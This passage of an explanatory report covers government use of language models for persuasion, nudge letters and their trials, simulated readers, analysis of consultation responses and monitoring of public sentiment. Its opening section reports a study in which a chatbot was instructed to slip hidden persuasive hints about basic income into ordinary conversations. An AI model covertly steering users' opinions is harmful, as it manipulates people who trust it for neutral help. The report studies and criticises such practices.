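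After five weeks, only a third of users in the first group had seen one of the hints. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everybody's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Hidden persuasion would probably reach fewer people in ordinary life, because the researchers had picked a subject that connects easily with jobs and money and paid users to hold at least ten conversations a week.

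The hints had little effect even on people who saw them. Velez and colleagues estimate it at about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A typical conversation with a hint had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

The comparison favours the open conversation in its timing, because people answered the questions right after it, while many had seen their last hint days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a hint within a day of the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure but still far below 0.36. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned second survey, so nobody knows how much of the 12 points would have lasted a month.

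Opinions on basic income were also easy to change, because few Americans have firm views about it. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. A company could change opinions more by training a model to persuade than by only changing its instructions, but users would be more likely to notice.

A government that gave its own chatbot such an instruction would be manipulating citizens, whether or not their opinions changed. It would also have few chances to influence them, since people mostly ask GOV.UK Chat about tax, driving and benefits. A question about benefits might lead to a discussion of basic income, but one about renewing a driving licence would not.

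### From the laboratory to the population

These are the main results, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Experiment | What people received | Immediate shift | Share left later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | One written message | 1.8 to 3.6 | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One written message | 6.1 to 6.9 | No figure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation | 9 to 10.5 | 36% to 42% after a month |
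| Chen and colleagues | One conversation | 9 | 57% after five weeks |
| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation | 12 | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hints | 1 | Not measured |

A survey counts only people who received the message. A ministry wants to know how much the whole population will move, which also depends on how many people read the message and how quickly they forget it:

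Population shift = points moved × share of people who read it × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a health ministry texts every adult a message in favour of flu vaccination. The message raises each reader's opinion of vaccination by 6 points, half of the adults read it, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. The average opinion among adults is then 6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 points higher than before the message.

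The ministry could instead invite everybody to discuss the vaccine with a chatbot. A conversation moves people by 9 points, but Brazil's chatbot message to students had an interaction rate of only 3.5%. At that rate the average opinion would rise by 9 × 0.035 × 0.4 = 0.13 points, about a tenth as much as with the text message. To match the text message, a third of all adults would have to talk to the chatbot.

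The formula can be badly wrong if the number of points comes from a different kind of experience than the one being predicted. For the study of the biased chatbot, multiplying the 0.36 standard deviations from the open conversation by the 60% of users who saw a hint and the 40% of the effect that lasts gives an expected shift of 0.086 standard deviations. The actual shift was 0.034, less than half of that, because a passing remark has a much weaker effect than a conversation about one subject. A ministry should therefore measure the effect of its message in the form in which people will actually encounter it.

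A shift of 1.2 points may mean that more or fewer than 1.2% of people have changed sides. In the study of basic income, a 12-point shift on the scale went with a 21-point change in the hypothetical vote, because many people were close enough to the middle to cross it. Where most people hold firm views, the same average shift might change very few votes. The formula also leaves out the people arguing against the vaccine, who compete with a vaccination campaign.

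Reaching people is usually the expensive part of persuading them. Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of getting voters to pay attention, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigns were much easier to expand. Governments already have people's addresses and write to them anyway, so they can add a paragraph about vaccination to every tax letter for almost nothing. But people open a tax letter to find out what they owe, so the paragraph's effect would probably be closer to that of a passing hint from a chatbot than to that of a message people are paid to read.

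## Nudges written and tested with language models

Most tax letters ask people to file or pay by a certain date rather than trying to change their opinions, and the tax authority judges the letters by how many people do so. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that alters behaviour without banning options or changing incentives much. Reminding people of the existing fine for late filing is a nudge, but raising the fine isn't.

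*Nudging taxpayers via instant messaging* (2025) reports a trial in which 37.7% of Indonesian taxpayers in the control group filed their annual return on time. A standard WhatsApp reminder raised this share by 3.3 percentage points, and a version with a deterrent message added another 1.9 points. A version that appealed to reciprocity, or giving something back, did no better than the standard reminder. Only 44.2% of people in the message groups received and read their message.

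### How governments test a letter

An agency lists the people who should get a letter. As in the persuasion experiments, a computer randomly assigns each person to one version of the letter or to a control group, which gets the usual letter or nothing. After the deadline, the agency checks its records to see who filed or paid. The difference between the groups is the effect of the letter.

Astorquiza-Bustos (2026), in *Nudges and Tax Compliance*, registered a typical trial in Medellín, Colombia. The city's finance office sends firms one of four letters reminding them to file a local tax declaration: a neutral reminder, a deterrent message, a message about social norms, or a combination of the last two. Some trials are very large. In 2018, the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a British government unit in 2010, tested six emails against no email on 11.2 million Indonesian taxpayers.

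Tests of nudges usually find small effects. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collected 126 trials by two American behavioural teams, covering more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of 17.2%. The average gain in 26 papers from academic journals was 8.7 percentage points.

Most of the gap comes from which results get published. In the academic papers, the median version went to 484 people, and a study of that size can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 pp or more. Its result would be statistically significant only above roughly 4.4 pp, so a nudge with a true effect of 1.4 pp would reach significance only if chance made it look about three times as large. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being published. The two government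 teams recorded every trial, so their average includes the failures.

In the 2022 version of their article, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. Academics more often met people in person or redesigned the choice, while agencies mostly sent letters and emails.

### Writing the versions

An official can give a language model an existing reminder and get 20 alternatives in a minute or two. The drafts are probably about as good as a professional's. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared AI adverts with adverts by human experts. The two did equally well when both were matched to the reader's personality, but when both used general persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, people preferred the AI adverts by 59.1% to 40.9%. They still preferred the AI adverts when they correctly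 guessed that AI had written them.

In two studies of donation appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that appeals written by AI got more donations and engagement than those written by humans. The AI appeals used more emotional and moral language, which may explain part of their success. Emotional pressure is harder to justify from a tax office than from a charity, because people have no choice about dealing with a tax office.

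None of this work tested letters from a public body, and much of it measured preferences rather than behavior. In *Rapid Development and Testing of Behavioral Text Message Reminders for Antidepressant Adherence*, 181 patients rated 83 reminders, about half of them written by AI, on how much each would help them remember their medication. As with the vaccine messages, such ratings can screen out poor drafts but don't show whether anyone took their medication more consistently.

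### Simulated readers

A model can also stand in for the people who would receive the letter. Researchers describe an invented person to the model, for example a self-employed plumber of 55, then show it the letter and ask how that person would respond. They repeat this for many invented people and each version of the letter. The difference between the versions' average answers is the predicted effect.

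The largest test is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard. Her team used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments, which had involved 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on nearly the same experiments, put the correlation at 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the model was not just recalling published results.

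GPT-4 was much worse at estimating the size of effects. It predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A result in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) is consistent with this, since a simulated reader that overreacts to small changes in wording will make every draft look effective. People also overestimate effects. Forecasters in DellaVigna and Linos's study guessed a median gain of 4 percentage points for the government trials, though people who ran nudges professionally guessed 1.95.

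A behavioural team could use forecasts that got effect sizes wrong if they ranked messages correctly, but ranking 20 drafts of the same letter is harder than telling strong messages from weak ones across 70 experiments on different subjects. Megastudies, which test many interventions against one outcome, are closer to the team's problem. On 15 of them, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations between predicted and actual effects, though the model still did about as well as a pool of experts. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

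Survey experiments also measure people's answers rather than their behaviour, which is what agencies care about. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used language models to predict the results of 276 experiments on real behaviour and were right 78% of the time. Predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The weakness with social norms matters for governments because telling people what their neighbours do is a standard nudge.

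In the *Nature* study, predictions were also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples than for others. A benefits office that serves many people whose responses the model predicts less well could choose a letter that suits other groups better.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments. Their simulated participants got the direction of the effects right but could misjudge the size, so they recommend using simulation to decide which treatments to test on people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable substitutes for real ones and proposes using the predictions alongside real responses.

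### A different text for each person

Ordinary software can already personalise a message. The research network J-PAL reports that in a 2013 British trial, people with unpaid court fines paid an average of £20.87 after a text message that included their name, compared with £14.73 after a standard one. A language model can also tailor the text to a person's circumstances and earlier replies.

Tailoring political arguments does little to make them more persuasive, and the best evidence from public services is similar. *Interventions to bolster benefits take-up* reports four field experiments in California with 542,804 low-income households that risked missing out on tax credits and pandemic payments. Simple outreach raised claims by 0.14 to 2 percentage points, and refining the wording and targeting households more precisely added almost nothing. People designed these messages, and no language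 model rewrote them for each recipient. Such rewriting could still help, but the result makes a large gain unlikely.

Trials in which a model writes each message have so far been small. Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, sent 54 people daily messages to encourage exercise for four weeks. Some messages came from templates, some from a model, and some from a model combined with an algorithm that learned which technique to use. Messages seemed no more helpful with the algorithm than with the model alone, but without the algorithm the model relied heavily on a single technique.

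Comparisons can also be unfair to traditional nudges. In *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025), a campus survey with 1,416 valid responses, the AI nudges included conservation tips and estimates that the traditional ones lacked, so any advantage could come from the extra information. The survey measured only what people intended to do.

### An adaptive trial, step by step

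In an ordinary trial, half the people may get the worse letter until the end. An adaptive trial changes the share of people who get each letter as results come in. *The AuTOMATIC trial* (Currie, Totterdell and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive trial of text reminders about children's vaccinations that ran almost automatically at 20 Australian clinics from 2021 to 2024. People wrote the messages, with help from a community group, but the procedure would be the same for messages written by a language model.

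1. **Prepare:** The team combined four wordings (neutral, benefits to the child, risks of delay, benefits to the community) with three sending dates, which made 12 versions. A control group got no reminder.
2. **Send:** Software searched clinic records every day for children who were due a vaccine and assigned their parents at random. The control group started with a fifth of parents, and each version with a fifteenth.
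3. **Observe:** The software checked whether the clinic vaccinated the child on time, meaning no later than 28 days after the due date.
4. **Shift:** After 1,500 results, and then after every 500 more, a statistical model recalculated the shares. A version got more parents if it was more likely to be the best, if its effect was still uncertain, or if few parents had received it.
5. **Stop:** After the third analysis, reminders looked clearly better than silence, so the team dropped the control group.

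In a study of 9,993 parents, reminders raised on-time vaccination by an estimated 6 percentage points (plausible range 2 to 11). Neutral wording probably did worse than the other versions, but no single version was clearly best.

In the raw counts, about 45% of children got their vaccine on time in both the control group and the group whose parents got a reminder. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the control group joined early in the trial and on-time vaccination then declined. The 6 pp difference appears only after a statistical adjustment for date and clinic. The adjustment seems sound, because an analysis restricted to parents who joined while the control group still existed gave a similar result. Still, shifting people during a trial makes the result depend more on the statistical model.

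Chance results early in a trial can also skew how the algorithm assigns parents. Some neutral versions did badly at the first analysis, so the algorithm assigned few parents to them during the period when on-time vaccination was most common. Currie and colleagues suggest that waiting longer before first shifting the assignments might have been better.

The algorithm optimised only for vaccinations recorded at the clinic that sent the reminder, so a reminder counted as a success even if the parent would otherwise have gone to another clinic. The team had no data on how the messages affected parents' beliefs about vaccination, so a frightening message would have scored the same as a reassuring one that led to as many vaccinations. As safeguards, independent statisticians monitored the trial and every message explained how to opt out, which only one parent did. But parents didn't know they were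 in a trial, because an ethics committee had waived consent.

Such a narrow measure would do more harm in debt collection. Suppose a council sends 100,000 payment demands, 3,000 of them by mistake. A friendly letter gets 30% of people to pay and a threatening one gets 35%, so the algorithm switches everyone to the threatening letter. If the people with mistaken demands respond like everyone else, 150 more of them now pay money they don't owe. The algorithm counts all 150 as successes, and its score doesn't include whether people borrowed money or lost sleep. The council could subtract refunds from the score, track complaints and calls to hardship lines, and keep sending one group the friendly letter throughout.

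Such safeguards are harder to apply when a language model writes new text during the trial. In the design of *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025), the algorithm chooses an instruction and the model then writes the message, so the same instruction can produce different texts for different recipients. Officials could approve 12 fixed reminders before a trial, but they can't approve these messages in advance. They would have to approve the instructions and check a sample of the output.

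### Why 20 versions need 2.7 million people

How many people a trial needs depends mainly on the difference it has to detect. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

People per version = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

To compare two versions of a message, an agency needs to send each version to about 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² people, where p is the share of people who already do what the agency wants and d is the smallest difference it wants to detect. If 30% of people pay on time and the agency wants to detect a gain of half a percentage point, each version needs 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.005² = 134,400 people.

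| Difference to detect | People per version | People for 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 1,344 | about 27,000 |
| 1.4 pp | about 17,100 | about 343,000 |
| 0.5 pp | 134,400 | about 2.7 million |

A language model can write 20 versions of a letter in a minute, but testing them properly takes about 2.7 million people. Even that number is optimistic, because if all 20 versions were exactly as good as the usual letter, the standard test at the 5% significance level would still flag one of them as different on average.

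The Australian trial had about 775 parents per version. At a 45% baseline, a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more between two versions. That is more than the whole estimated effect of sending a reminder, so it's not surprising that the trial found no winner. Shifting more parents to the better-performing versions during a trial helps when one version is clearly best, but it can't find a winner among versions that are nearly equal.

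Simulated readers are most useful for narrowing down drafts before a trial. If they cut 20 drafts to three, the trial needs about 403,000 people instead of 2.7 million. But they might discard the best draft, and nobody would find out because the trial wouldn't include it.

### What cheap wording changes

Most of the cost of these trials came from work other than drafting. The Australian trial cost about A$210,000, most of it spent during the four years between the grant and the first participant, while the team built the software. A language model can draft messages for free, but it doesn't shorten the wait for results or supply more recipients.

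Small gains can still be worthwhile because a better letter costs no more to send than a worse one. Half a percentage point among a million taxpayers is 5,000 people. *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* reports that each dollar spent on simple outreach in California brought households between $50 and more than $8,000 in benefits. But few households had claimed before the outreach, and the reported increases imply that no more than about 3% did afterward. Most of the gain came from simply contacting people, and better wording could not get the remaining households to claim.

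Helping people with the task itself may do more than sending them letters. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave some households a chatbot that helped with property tax appeals. Of these households, 50.5% filed an appeal without a human agent, compared with 41.4% of those without the chatbot. This gain isn't directly comparable with the results for letters, because households in the study were unusually ready to act even without the chatbot. The gain was smaller among less-advantaged households, which often need the help most.

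### Hypernudging

A reminder letter is the same for everyone, and the nudge ends when the reader puts it down. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) argued that steering based on big data is different in kind. Software can watch how each person responds and keep changing what it shows them, which makes the nudge personal and hard to escape. She later widened the argument in *Algorithmic regulation*, which described systems that continually collect data and automatically refine themselves to reach a preset goal.

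A tax office could build such a system from the parts described above. If it learned that a taxpayer opens messages on Sunday evenings, shortly after payday, and last paid after a warning about court, it would send the next message on a Sunday with a firmer warning. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) has already tested a milder version in a five-week trial with 233 university residents in Beijing, using an agent that wrote and updated energy-saving messages based on each person's profile and past interactions.

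The philosopher John Danaher explains in IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* that Yeung's worry is about freedom. A reader can notice the technique in an ordinary nudge letter, and critics can argue about the letter. But if software adjusts every message to the reader's weak points, the reader sees only a series of reasonable messages. Private firms also often hold the data this requires. *Nudge units and data-driven nudging*, from bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital change, warns that cooperation between governments and companies such as telecoms providers will shift power further away from individuals.

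Sceptics can point out that government nudges change the behaviour of about 1.4 people in 100, and that choosing the message more precisely added almost nothing in California. Public bodies also work under constraints that advertisers don't have. DellaVigna and Linos could study every trial by the two American teams because both teams had kept full records, and the Australian trial had an ethics committee and outside monitors.

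The small average effects are only partly reassuring. A gain of 1.4 percentage points across all recipients could be a gain of 14 points among the most anxious or confused tenth and none among the rest. The trials also measured single letters or short series, whereas Yeung is concerned with steering that continues for years. The records exist because two teams chose to keep them, and outsiders would find personalized messages harder to check, as they do with tailored campaigns.

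But if personal steering achieves as little as the trials suggest, a government loses little by ruling it out. It could send each person one of a few published versions, keep a control group, and still get most of the 1.4 percentage points.

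## Monitoring public sentiment and reading consultation responses

To find out what people think of a plan, a government can use a language model to sort both the submissions it receives and the posts people write online. People who answer a consultation, comment on a proposed rule or file a complaint have chosen to address the government, and they expect officials to read what they wrote. Software collects the online posts, which people wrote for friends or strangers.

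### From a pile of replies to a new announcement

Suppose a health ministry wants to charge for parking at hospitals.

1. **Collect:** The ministry downloads the consultation replies, transcribes calls to its helpline, or buys public posts that mention hospital parking.
2. **Filter:** Software removes spam, duplicates and off-topic texts, and ideally names and addresses.
3. **Classify:** A model labels each text as for, against or neutral, which is a form of sentiment analysis. "About time, this took ten years!" sounds angry but supports the plan, so the instructions should ask for the writer's position, not the tone.
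4. **Group:** A model finds recurring themes, such as "night staff have no bus home", and links each text to one or more of them.
5. **Summarise:** Officials get counts, sample quotations and a page of prose.
6. **Respond:** The press office adds a line to the next announcement saying that night staff can park free.

If one step leaves out an argument, later steps can't recover it. For example, if no theme covers the objections of wheelchair users, the counts, the summary and the announcement will all omit them.

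Strict instructions can improve a summary, but not the search that selects the comments it is based on. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises public comments from local meetings. Its model must cite a comment for every claim, describe disagreements and flag thin evidence. However, it writes each summary from only ten comments. Readers can use the citations to check the summary's claims, but they can't tell from them what the search missed.

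### How Britain's Consult tool finds themes

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some get more than 100,000 replies. Analysts usually read some of the replies, agree on a list of themes, and then mark which of those themes appear in each remaining reply. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI team, splits this work between software and officials.

The software groups similar replies to each question, writes a long list of possible themes and condenses it. Policy officials read the themes alongside example replies and can merge, split, rename or add themes. A language model then goes through the replies one at a time and marks the themes that apply. In the tests, reviewers saw each reply next to its marked themes and could change the selection before saving.

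The team scores Consult by treating the reviewer's final ticks as correct. If Consult ticked only theme A for a reply and the reviewer changed this to A and C, Consult's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 0.67. The team averages these scores over all replies.

| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier test |
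| Water industry review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefit reform | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Scottish figures come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), and the water figures from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. *Consult Evaluation* reports that the benefits test was the largest, with 125 people checking 87,738 replies. Reviewers left the themes Consult had assigned unchanged for 73% of replies.

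### Did the reviewers really agree?

The benefits reviewers edited Consult's answers instead of writing their own, and spent a median of 19 seconds on each reply. A tired reviewer who presses "save" counts as agreeing. People also tend to be pulled towards an existing answer, which psychologists call anchoring. The *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), from Britain's Department for Transport, gives an idea of the size of this effect with a similar tool. It reports an F1 score of 0.93 when people edited the tool's ticks, but 0.75 when people and the tool worked separately. The two tests used different questions, and crowdsourced workers did some of the separate coding, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap.

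Anchoring probably raised the score for human agreement on benefits too, because both reviewers started from Consult's ticks. Officials also revised the themes between the test of two reviewers and the test of Consult against one, so 0.71 and 0.82 aren't strictly comparable. The procedure greatly affected the scores for replies from a campaign website. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the follow-up with a single reviewer, Consult scored 0.86.

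The UK government also announced that Consult agreed with one or both groups of water experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because it's easier to match either of two groups than to match one particular group.

Consult is weakest on arguments outside its list of themes. In the Scottish test, reviewers marked 793 replies as "Other" because they raised a point that wasn't listed, while Consult marked only 47. It often recorded such replies as giving no reason. In the benefits test, Consult had no equivalent option, though reviewers needed one for 4.5% of replies, or about 3,200. The transport tool searches separately for rare but important points, but when the tool worked alone, it found only 75% of the main themes that people had found.

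Makinson and colleagues argue that officials care mostly about the ranking of themes, which barely changed after review. But for the question they chose as an illustration, the reviewers reversed the order of Consult's two most common themes. Consult had the first theme ahead by 318 to 277, while the reviewers had the second ahead by 329 to 250. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from the reviewers.

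Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water consultation in about two hours for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours. That averages 1.6 seconds per response, so they must have checked only a sample. The government hopes to save 75,000 days of staff time a year, worth £20 million. Software also processes every reply, whereas analysts sometimes read only a sample when a consultation is very large.

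### American agencies and public comments

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. The health department (HHS) used a language model on comments about a proposed rule for Head Start, a programme for young children from poor families. The model tagged comments by topic, sentiment and intent and drafted summaries, according to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*. The project ended in February 2024. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now also uses generative AI on comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

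In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. The models identified support or opposition correctly 91% to 96% of the time. But when each model chose its own themes, all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of comments. With a fixed list of 17 categories written by experts, they agreed on 30%.

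One convenience store worker commented that fresh food would spoil if shops had to keep a set number of items on display. One model labeled the comment "inventory waste" and another labeled it "small business impact". Both labels are reasonable, but the first might lead an official to change the stocking numbers and the second to exempt small shops. An agency that uses only one model would see only one of these labels.

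In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the civil rights lawyer Jonathan Walter warns that officials could instruct a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He points out that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had already used ChatGPT to pick out research grants related to diversity.

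### When 5% opposition looks like 13.5%

A model that identifies texts opposing a policy can miss some of them and wrongly flag other texts. Its sensitivity is the share of opposing texts that it finds, and its specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves out. Suppose a ministry uses a model with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 on 1,000 posts, 50 of which oppose a hospital parking charge. The model finds 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. The ministry therefore counts 135 opposing posts, or 13.5%, when the true share is 5%.

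The errors don't cancel out, because the model can wrongly flag far more posts than it can miss. Even with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, opposition of 5% would show up as 9.5%. Collecting more posts doesn't help. With 10,000 posts, the usual margin of error would give a range of about 12.8% to 14.2%, which makes the wrong answer look precise.

A standard correction from epidemiology solves the problem if the ministry knows the two error rates:

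True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035 ÷ 0.7 = 0.05, or 5%.

To estimate the error rates, people have to label a random sample of posts by hand, and small mistakes in the estimates matter. If the specificity is 0.92 but the ministry assumes 0.9, it sees 11.6% opposition and corrects this to 2.3%, less than half the true figure. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 hand-labelled posts that don't oppose the policy. The error rates also change with the subject and the model, so the ministry can't reuse last year's estimates.

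### Whose opinions get counted

No formula can correct for people who never wrote anything. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets by American adults. Consultations miss people too, which is why the Department for Transport advises its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage. Of the more than 9,200 comments on a Head Start proposal, 46 discussed tribal programmes or Indigenous children. According to Turtle Talk's *What the Record Shows* (2026), nobody could verify from the public record that any of those 46 came from a tribe or a tribal Head Start provider.

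Models may also misread some of the people who do write. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that summaries may be less faithful for languages with little training data. Sarcasm is also a problem, because a complaint such as "Lovely, three more hours on hold" uses friendly words, and even a human reader can miss the sarcasm in a short post without context. The benefits test of Consult found almost the same accuracy for people with and without a disability, but it could only compare people who had replied.

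Campaigns can inflate counts of consultation responses. Agencies usually treat thousands of identical letters as one campaign, which software finds by looking for near-duplicates. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of US rulemaking comments for testing AI, notes that campaigns increasingly vary the wording, sometimes with a language model, which stops this method from working. Schmitz and colleagues collected cases of AI-related surges in responses, including consultations on British local plans, German environmental assessments and Japan's energy strategy.

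A varied letter may still come from a real person who holds the view it expresses. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) therefore suggests checking that a real person sent each comment, without excluding people who had help from AI. Totals also depend on what officials count as a response. For the water review, the campaign group 38 Degrees submitted a report of the views of over 28,000 people, which an official could count as one response or as 28,000.

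Comment counts can be wrong even when no AI is involved. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the US government's comment website could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a research grants rule that had about 164,000. These totals shape news coverage, but they have little legal weight because, as Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

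### Using the results in the next message

The best argument for monitoring public sentiment is that it shows where people are confused while there is still time to help. If hundreds of people ask online whether a flood warning covers their side of the river, the next warning can include a map. In 2018 Alex Aiken, then head of British government communications, described how a monitoring unit noticed false stories spreading online after air strikes on Syria. The government's own account of the strikes didn't appear in the first 15 pages of Google results, and the unit got it to the top within hours.

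The same loop can make complaints go away without fixing their cause. If anger about hospital parking falls when the ministry replaces "charge" with "contribution", the monitoring will record a success, even though patients still pay the same. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation describes a hypothetical agency that uses AI to draft a rule, analyse the comments and write the replies. The public might get more individual answers than ever without getting a better rule.

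### From the public mood to a named person

Officials can turn a measure of public mood into a list of critics without new technology. Monitoring systems usually store each post with its author's account name, so an official only has to sort the results by author instead of by theme. Labelling errors are much more serious in such a list. In the parking example, 95 of the 135 posts labelled as opposed, or 70%, don't oppose the charge. The formula corrects the total but can't identify the mislabelled posts.

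People can also misread a post badly. In 2012 US border officers turned back Leigh Van Bryan, a British tourist who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", which he said was slang for partying.

American immigration agencies have since made such screening routine. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. That June the department told student visa applicants to make their profiles public. At a trial that summer over the deportation of pro-Palestinian academics, an official testified that analysts had looked into more than 5,000 names, most from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. The judge ruled in September that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech.

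China monitors online opinion on a much larger scale, and state media estimated in 2013 that two million people worked as public opinion analysts. In 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive posts, including complaints about corruption and rural poverty. The dataset contained the phrase "public opinion work", but it didn't show who had built the system. OpenAI has banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that were used to ask ChatGPT for help designing social media monitoring tools.

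Some democracies also monitor domestic critics. The Observer reported in 2023 that England's Department for Education had kept files on the social media posts of education specialists who criticised its policies.

### What people stop writing

People may say less if they think the state is watching. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by almost 30% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence. The study measured what people read rather than what they said, and changes in the news may explain part of the drop.

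In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) tested speech more directly. She reminded some participants of government monitoring, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about US air strikes. The reminder made some people, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified, less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular. At the 2025 trial, foreign professors testified that they had given up protests, travel or publishing. They were reacting to arrests as well as monitoring, so their testimony doesn't isolate the effect of being watched.

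Sentiment data also become misleading when critics stop posting. If 20% of the people who post about a policy oppose it, and half of these opponents stop posting, opposition among the remaining posters falls to 11%. A ministry that doesn't know why may conclude that its campaign has worked.

### Legal limits

EU data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, and a social media post is still personal data even if anyone can read it. A public body needs a legal basis and a specific purpose to collect such posts. The extra protection for political opinions does not cover information that people have clearly made public themselves, so it is weaker for open accounts. The law does not apply to national security.

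The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. They would apply to an agency that judged callers' anger from their voices, but not to one that ran sentiment analysis on the transcripts.

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech, unless a statute allows it, the person agrees or the record is part of an authorised law enforcement activity. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover the students whose accounts the State Department reviews.

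## Rules on telling citizens that AI was used

Thomas Elsbury, the tax adviser who suspected that HMRC had used AI in its letters, got an answer only after a tribunal ruled against HMRC. In California, a state agency that uses AI to write to someone about a benefit must disclose this at the top of the letter. The European Union requires disclosure for chatbots and some published texts, but generally not for a letter to one person. Britain and Australia rely more on public descriptions of the systems their agencies use, but people can't tell from these whether AI wrote a particular message.

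### California's disclaimer

Since January 2025, section 11549.66 of the California Government Code has applied to state agencies that use generative AI to "directly communicate with a person regarding government services and benefits". The agency must include a disclaimer that AI generated the communication. The law leaves the exact wording to the agency but fixes the position:

- In letters, emails and other occasional messages, the disclaimer appears prominently at the start.
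- In chats, it stays prominently on the screen throughout.
- In phone calls and other audio, a voice gives it at the start and again at the end.
- In videos, it stays prominently on the screen throughout.

The message must also explain how to reach a human employee, or link to a page that does. For a family whose notice gives the wrong household size, this information is probably more useful than the disclaimer, because an employee can correct the number.

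The law does not cover cities and counties. Older chatbots that only display stored answers are also exempt, because they generate nothing. The law does not require disclaimers on press releases, social media posts or public health campaigns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2412* (2026), an analysis of a bill that would have extended the law to these communications.

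It is less clear whether a letter needs a disclaimer when a model drafts it and an official edits and sends it. The section has no exemption for human review, so on a broad reading it does. But the section doesn't define "directly communicate", and an agency could argue that the official is the one communicating. The section sets no penalty, so an agency that chooses the narrow reading risks little.

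### The bill that would have extended it

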